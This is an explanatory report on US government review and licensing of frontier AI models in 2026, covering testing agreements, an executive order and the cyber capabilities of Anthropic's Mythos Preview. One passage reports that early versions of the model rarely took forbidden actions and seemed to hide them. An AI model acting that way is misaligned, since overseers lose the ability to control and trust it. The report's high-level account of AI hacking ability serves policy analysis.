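# Government review and licensing of frontier AI models before release, and government shareholding in AI companies

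## What it means for a government to review or license an AI model

In a government review of an AI model, a public body, or someone acting on its behalf, examines the model before the developer releases it. Licensing goes further by legally barring the developer from releasing the model, or releasing it to some users, without the government's permission. Governments have long licensed medicines, aircraft and banks, but they are new to reviewing or licensing the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the United States, a small civilian office began to arrange tests with a few developers in 2024. The security agencies joined in 2026, mostly without new law, mainly because new models had become good at breaking into computer systems. That year, politicians and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also discussed whether the government should own shares in the companies it reviews.

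### Models, releases and copies

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of their time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, has much the same definition. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading American developers. It also counts Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among the developers of frontier models. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now, so a government that wants to review frontier models needs a further rule, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, to decide which models count at a given time.

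Developers can also release a model more or less openly. In a restricted preview, the developer gives access only to selected organisations, often called trusted partners, usually so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before everyone else gets the model. OpenAI began this way with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. In the usual commercial general release, the model stays on the company's servers, and customers send it requests through an app or through a programming interface that other software can use. The most open form of release is to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run an open-weight model without the developer.

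Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their pages, and the *International AI Safety Report* credits this with stopping many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still get the model from someone who saved a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a developer who runs a model on its own servers can monitor and limit its use, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards, and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and anyone who has the copy can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then pass the altered version on. A developer who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can only publish a repaired version and hope that people switch, whereas a hosted model can be repaired for all users at once.

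A mistake in review is therefore more serious for an open-weight model. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, unless someone has stolen the weights, but nobody can recall weights that have been published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the test thresholds for triggering precautions should be lower for open-weight models. This conclusion has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models itself. The framework also discusses the benefits of open weights at length: outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals or ministries can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and small language communities can adapt the model. Open models also limit what review of hosted models can achieve. The *International AI Safety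 Report* estimated in February 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a government that holds back a hosted model may delay access to similar capabilities by only months.

### From reporting to withdrawal

Governments have several options between leaving developers alone and licensing them. The table orders these by how much control the government has over the decision to release a model.

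| Degree of involvement | What the developer must do | What the government can do | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Give the government specified information | Read it, ask questions, penalise silence | A US employer must report a death at work within eight hours |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may hand over a model | Test the model and pass on the findings | Makers of genetically modified crops consult the US Food and Drug Administration before sale, though no law obliges them to |
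| Notification | Tell the government before release | Prepare for the release | Organisers of a protest march in England give the police advance notice |
| Waiting period | Notify, then hold the release for a fixed time | Examine the model, and use some other power if it wants to stop the release | Companies planning a large merger in the US file papers and usually wait 30 days |
| Licence | Obtain permission | Refuse, or attach conditions | A new drug needs approval; a new type of aircraft needs a certificate |
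| Power to withdraw | Stop supplying the model when ordered | End a release that has already begun | A supervisor in the European Union can revoke a bank's licence |

The steps are not ordered by legal force, because a reporting duty is legally binding and voluntary testing is not. A government can also skip steps. For example, it can have the power to withdraw products it never licensed, as with recalls of faulty cars.

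The biggest change is from a waiting period to a licence. If the government does nothing during a waiting period, the developer may release the model when the period ends. Under a licence, the developer needs approval first, so government inaction blocks the release, whether the office has found a danger or has too few staff.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed licensing proposal, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it at all. It compares the first to drug approval, where a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. It compares the second to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the US before anyone may fly it, even as a test. The argument for licensing development is that a model can do harm before its release, because thieves can steal it and the company may already be using it internally.

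A developer with no legal duty to get the government's approval before releasing a model may still wait for it because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. This is called de facto licensing, and the Center for American Progress applies the term to the American arrangements of 2026. Whether the term fits depends on how real the threat behind a government request is, which readers cannot determine from the text of a voluntary agreement.

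### American policy before 2026

In the United States, one of the first prominent calls for licensing came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away", according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's Chief Testifies Before Congress, Calls for New Agency*. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that applying it to the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a legislative framework that would have set up an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

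Congress enacted none of this, and when Altman next testified, in May 2025, the subject had shifted to competition with China. He asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, Goldman (2025) compared the two appearances and noted that the later one had little to do with safety.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies training the very largest models to tell the federal government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. This was milder than a licence, because companies did not need permission to release their models. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according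 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Voluntary testing lasted longer. The Biden administration founded an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the tests and that other frontier developers had not signed.

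In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the change, criticized regulation "under the guise of national security" but kept the core of the institute's work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to be the industry's main point of contact in the government.

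On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, having renegotiated its two older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified work of the 2025 mandate. Under these agreements, the companies still decide whether to release their models.

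The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is fragile. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that no statute establishes it. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the office in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to spend heavily on expertise and secure testing before arguing about licences, because these take years to build. They reject a hands-off policy because they think no government will leave a technology with large military uses alone forever. They also reject a licensing system modelled on drug approval, under which a company would first have to prove its system safe. They argue that governments are bad at predicting technology and that rules are hard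 to undo once in place. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. The difficulty is that governments may not have years to prepare. The paper was published in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. By 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit such models for voluntary review.

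### Regulatory capture

Anyone who proposes government approval of products has to answer an old objection from economics, that the approval will end up serving the companies that already sell them. The classic source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. This process later became known as regulatory capture.

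Stigler argued that an industry gains more when the state keeps new firms out than when it pays a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share the money. A licence keeps firms out well, since operating without one is an offence. He observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses little, while the favoured industries gain a lot. Stigler estimated that the quotas on imported oil cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. That was too little to make it worth studying oil policy, let alone organising against it. The oil companies gained enough from the quotas to justify lobbying permanently. A politician who refused such favours to ten large industries would face well-funded opposition from all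 ten at the next election and gain little support from voters in return.

In AI, the regulator's ignorance matters at least as much as the voters' ignorance that Stigler wrote about. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which favours licensing, concedes that a regulator without enough expertise of its own risks capture, because the industry knows so much more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), far more hostile to regulation, also finds the risk of capture greatest where technology moves fast, resources are concentrated and the companies hold the information. CAISI has already had trouble appointing someone with the relevant expertise. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become its director, but lost the post after four days. White House officials reportedly distrusted his ties to Anthropic. The people who understand frontier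 models best have mostly worked for the companies that make them, so an agency that rules them all out will depend on what the companies tell it.

Economists disagree about how far regulatory capture extends. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese admire Stigler's article but think its best-known sentence exaggerates. Within a decade or so of the article's publication, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to explain if industries control their own regulation. Industry had also fought a wave of environmental and consumer rules and lost. Stigler's statistical evidence was also thin. He showed that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways restricted trucks where the two competed. But states with longer hauls also tend to be sparsely populated, so heavy trucks endanger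 fewer people there.

Sam Peltzman, who put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976, modelled regulators as balancing the support of several groups, so industry gets only part of what it wants. He also held that a rule can both protect the public and favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug approval, whose costs an established company can bear far more easily than a small innovator can. This weaker version of Stigler's theory seems the right one to apply to AI. It doesn't imply that a review of frontier models is a favour to OpenAI or Google, but it is a good reason to check what the review would cost a newcomer.

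### Five questions for any system of review

Any arrangement for reviewing or licensing AI models depends on who decides and what standard they apply. A civilian laboratory, an intelligence agency and a president have different skills and answer to different people. The standard is what a model must do, or fail to do, to change the decision. It helps to consider the two separately, because one official may control both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for having the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the threshold and rule on which models exceed it.

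The authority behind a review matters because a company can challenge a statutory order in court but has little to challenge when an official makes a request. What the government publishes also matters, since outsiders cannot tell an even-handed decision from a favour if they see neither the criteria nor the result. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly naming one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's.

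The last question is what the decider stands to gain. In Stigler's account, politicians collected votes and campaign money from the industries they protected. A government that owns shares in one developer has a more direct interest in how it treats that developer's rivals, and so does a president whose family has invested in one. The gain may also be non-financial. The NSA both defends government computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the Congressional Research Service describes the review period as time to probe a model for defensive and offensive uses.

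## Claude Mythos Preview and the security argument for review

The American reviews of 2026 began with alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of its skill at breaking into software. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a program's security, and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could do both far better than any model it had trained before.

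### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. But in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) thought that an attacker would struggle to make much use of the FFmpeg flaw.

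Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They ran the test without Firefox's sandbox, which separates the browser from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, adds that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. The 181 successes therefore measure how reliably the model turns flaws into working exploits, not how many different flaws it can exploit. Mythos Preview still outperformed its predecessors when those two flaws were removed.

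Three other details in the technical account matter more for policy than the test scores. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, which turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, cost less than $20,000 in total. The model's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer is pursuing, without Anthropic training it specifically for hacking.

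According to the system card, outside testers found that an early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own. But it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, described the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concluded from the same results that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

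Anthropic gave the model first to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

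Anthropic discussed the model with US officials throughout, but decided on its own to hold it back. It stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous models, had not required this. Another company with the same model and rules could have put it on sale.

### How large the advance was

Some security experts doubted the story. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

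*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most careful public attempt to settle the matter. It was published on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which was later withdrawn, along with Fable 5, under an export-control order. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index and plotted the leading models over time. In April, Mythos Preview had a level of skill that the trend since early 2025 would have reached around November, a lead of about seven months (90% confidence interval: three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some testers had seen little difference between the two models, which Epoch AI attributes to their using an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

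Epoch AI was much less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better tool may not explain the whole rise, because the organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage here probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

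So Schneier may well have been right about finding flaws, but the evidence on exploits is strong, and exploits were what worried Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Defenders also benefit from this ability, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but they can often repair a flaw without one, while attackers need one. An advance in writing exploits alone therefore probably favours attackers more than an equal advance in both finding flaws and writing exploits would.

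### From a dangerous skill to a government review

The argument for review begins with the overlap between the skills needed to attack software and to defend it. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A developer will therefore find it hard to help people repair software without also helping people attack it.

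It therefore matters who gets the model first. Defenders have to find a flaw, check it, write a patch and get it installed on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks the patch. If both sides receive the model on the same day, the attacker will often finish first. A head start lets defenders do some of this work before attackers have the model.

A company can arrange a head start by itself, as Anthropic did. The reason to involve a government is that most of the loss from an attack made with a developer's model falls on the hospital, bank or water company attacked, and on the people who depend on it. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A developer that delays a release loses revenue immediately and may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Fear of lawsuits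 and a damaged reputation give it a reason to wait, but no company could pay for the damage from an attack affecting that many people.

Governments also have threat intelligence that companies lack. An agency that watches foreign hackers may know which networks they have entered and which kinds of flaw they are using, and could tell a developer which systems need repair most urgently. This is the weakest part of the argument, because outsiders can't check secret evidence and an agency could pass on a warning without reviewing the model. It is a better reason for developers and agencies to cooperate than for giving an agency any say over the release.

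### What 30 days buys

How much a head start helps depends mostly on how long repairs take. The following example illustrates this with invented dates. Trusted partners receive a model on 1 March and everyone else on 31 March, which matches the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. The partners find a flaw on the first day. Attackers find it as soon as they get the model, and could not have found it earlier. The last two columns compare this with a release to everyone on 1 March.

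| Time until the patch is installed | Date of installation | Days exposed without a head start | Days exposed with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 21 March | 20 | 0 |
| 60 days | 30 April | 60 | 30 |
| 120 days | 29 June | 120 | 90 |

The head start removes all of the exposure when installation takes 20 days, half when it takes 60 and a quarter when it takes 120. If a third of the affected computers fall in each row, average exposure drops from about 67 days to 40. That reduction is worth having, but the slowest third would still be open to attack for three months.

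Real repair times vary widely. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update of 22 May that shares its title with the launch announcement. A company that owns its code and can send updates straight to its users is near the top of the table. Open-source software often depends on volunteers and takes longer to repair. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and about 45 days after a patch appears so that users can install it. Both are longer than the 30-day window.

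Months later, most of the reported flaws still had no known patch. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws, of which 97 (6%) had been patched, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list by Coopersmith (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. These counts cover flaws found by all of its Claude models, and users may not have installed the published patches. The models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by then, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. People have to check each finding before anyone can repair it, and Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, is meant to ease this bottleneck.

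These numbers probably overstate the danger somewhat. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' about five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. Even so, 30 days is far too little time to clear the backlog, though a few well-staffed companies could repair their most important products in that time.

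### Open-weight models that follow within months

A head start is useful only while attackers have nothing comparable. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as strong as Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). OpenAI also planned to restrict access, so its progress did not by itself give attackers a comparable model. An open-weight release would give them one, because no one can restrict who uses it.

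The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and described it as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5 in general ability (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). British and American government testers found a larger gap in hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit writing (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*), while the leading American models averaged about 76% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, whereas the best American models did so in about 20.

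In the same assessment, however, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This was one of the two AISI simulations that Mythos Preview had solved. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar lag on another set of long attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model could solve any of them at the end of 2025, closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done the same.

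The lag therefore depends on the capability measured. It was under four months for occasionally completing one such attack, and longer for reliably writing exploits. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast covered developers of both closed and open models.

The objection is stronger against long delays than short ones. A head start only has to be shorter than the lag, and a 30-day review fits easily within the 111-day lag. In the worked example, even a 111-day head start would leave the slowest computers exposed for nine days, and any delay beyond the lag would achieve very little.

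Open-weight developers can also limit their models' hacking ability or delay a release. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, after finding that it had got into both the training text and the practice tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk.

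This helps less than it might seem to, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor at hacking, and anyone who downloads it can try to train the missing skill back in. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Each new closed model moves that frontier, so Moonshot could then release a stronger open model and still meet its aim. An American review can give defenders time before this happens, but it cannot control when Moonshot publishes.

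### Defenders who have to wait

Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The same reasoning counts against any restricted preview. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. A small hospital's software supplier could not use the model to look for flaws in its own products, and would still face attackers once similar models spread.

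Anthropic answers that the supplier does not have to sit idle. Carlini and colleagues had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with the older Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, and they advised defenders to start with the models already on sale. Business customers used a later public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Epoch AI's findings support this answer, since Mythos Preview stood out for writing exploits, a skill defenders need less. But if public models can find most of the same flaws, the partners also gained less from their early access than the launch suggested.

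A developer can also widen access to a preview in stages. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply to join. Someone must still decide who qualifies, and a mistaken refusal leaves a defender without the tool. That harm is less visible than an attack, so a cautious reviewer will tend to underestimate it.

### Risks outside a cyber test

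Under Executive Order 14409, a model's cyber capability determines whether it counts as a covered frontier model. This test leaves out the biological risks described in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Experts found that the model could save even specialists substantial time on work relevant to known biological weapons, so Anthropic put filters on it. Anthropic judged that the model could not help as much with new weapons worse than past pandemics, because the model's scientific judgement was too poor.

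Anthropic also wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-behaved model so far but probably posed the greatest risk of harm from the model's own misbehaviour. A more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it ignores instructions. In rare cases, early versions had taken forbidden actions, and in even fewer they had seemed to hide them. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely from 24 February. A government test tied to public release would have come six weeks too late to inform that decision.

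There are still reasons to begin with cyber skill. Testers can check directly whether an exploit works, while judging a model's biological weapons risk takes months of expert trials, and the result can still be disputed. Mythos Preview's hacking skill also grew out of general progress in coding and reasoning, so a high cyber score might be a rough warning that a model has become dangerous in other ways.

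Kimi K3.1 Pro is a problem for that last idea. Moonshot lowered the model's hacking score while keeping its general coding skills, so a developer could do the same to stay below a cyber threshold without making the model any safer in biology or easier to control. Hacking ability and other dangerous abilities can also diverge without the developer intending it. Mythos Preview did worse than two of its weaker predecessors on one of Anthropic's biological tests, which involved evading the checks companies make on synthetic DNA orders.

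## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished review framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can impose duties on a private company only where a statute gives the president that power. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, but Trump's, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no particular statute. Much of the order is about defending computer systems, including through the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Section 3 covers the review of AI models in about 300 words.

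### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the Pentagon, acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government systems. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

Under section 3(a), the departments create a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

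The text is unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models are above it. Read literally, the sentence covers only setting the threshold. Section 3(b) then lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model is above it, but doesn't name the official who answers. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director both decisions, and the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as the gatekeeper. In practice the director probably does make both, since an official without the classified benchmark could not apply it.

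The rest of section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government then choose trusted partners for early access. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might use covered models to defend themselves. The process starts at the developer's request, and nothing in the order obliges it to make one. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

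### The government's 30 days

The 30-day window in the order runs before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" makes the government the first trusted partner. It can have the model to itself for up to 30 days, before the selected companies and then the public get it. Many reports misdescribe this window. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places it before the model's public release.

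This weakens the case for the window as a head start for defenders. In the earlier example, trusted partners had the model from 1 March and everyone else had it from 31 March. Under the order, the government alone could have it during those 30 days, and no bank or software company would repair anything unless an agency passed on what it had found. If the partners then had 30 days, the public would get the model on 30 April, 60 days after the review began. The order sets no length for the partners' period, when most of the repairs would happen. It also has no provision for a government review that is unfinished by day 30.

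### What the order disclaims

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as the source of a power to block a release, but they keep any such power they have under other laws. Section 5(a) expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted consistently with the order's text when it used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

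Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Executive orders routinely include this clause, but it matters more than usual here because a company's protections in the review come mainly from the order. If the government keeps a model for 45 days or chooses partners the developer objects to, the developer can't sue for breach of the order, and an informal request to wait longer gives it little else to challenge in court.

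Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticized the order in its first week for resting on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The NSA's benchmark does not go through that process, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone affected, and can be sued over the result.

A developer can still legally refuse to take part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a note for lawyers, says participation may prove close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. A source told Axios in August 2026 that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

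### The cancelled signing

Trump had planned to sign a different version on 21 May. The day before, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft with several layers of government review, first to decide which models it covered and then to assess them before public release. Trump then cancelled the signing, saying he worried the order would be too burdensome. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recalled that for several days the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and others appeared to have lobbied successfully to stop the order. Trump signed it on 2 June, with one change.

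The change was probably to the length of the review. Mondaq reports that the 30-day window replaced a 90-day one. Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source that cites news reports, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories had asked for 14 days. It also says that Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called Trump before he withdrew the draft, but the White House has not confirmed the calls. Tech Jack Solutions describes the review in the draft as mandatory, which other accounts do not.

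If these reports are right, people with a financial interest in the outcome helped cut the review by two thirds. But the shorter review is also easier to defend on security grounds. A 90-day government review followed by 30 days for trusted partners would have taken 120 days, longer than the 111 days between the Mythos announcement and the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. Attackers might therefore have had a comparable open model before most defenders had the closed one.

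Officials were still working on the text after the cancelled signing. Government records list a draft dated 24 May that includes a discussion of legal authorities between the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on its powers.

### What has leaked from the framework

The voluntary framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmark. The official said that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it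 was unclassified.

The next day, White House staff went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. People briefed on the meetings described parts of the document to reporters, mainly for a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. Their account differs from the order in several places.

| Matter | Text of the order | Leaked account of the framework |
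|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework, with no restrictions once released |
| Reviewers | NSA director makes the determination after consulting others | Officials from several offices |
| Stage of the model | "Under development" | As close to public release as possible |
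| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |

The leaked definition of a covered model is the most worrying part because it uses the phrase "national security risks," which could include almost anything. If the leak is accurate and the classified threshold doesn't narrow the phrase, officials can include or exclude nearly any advanced closed model. With a cyber threshold, even a secret one, two testers could at least compare their measurements.

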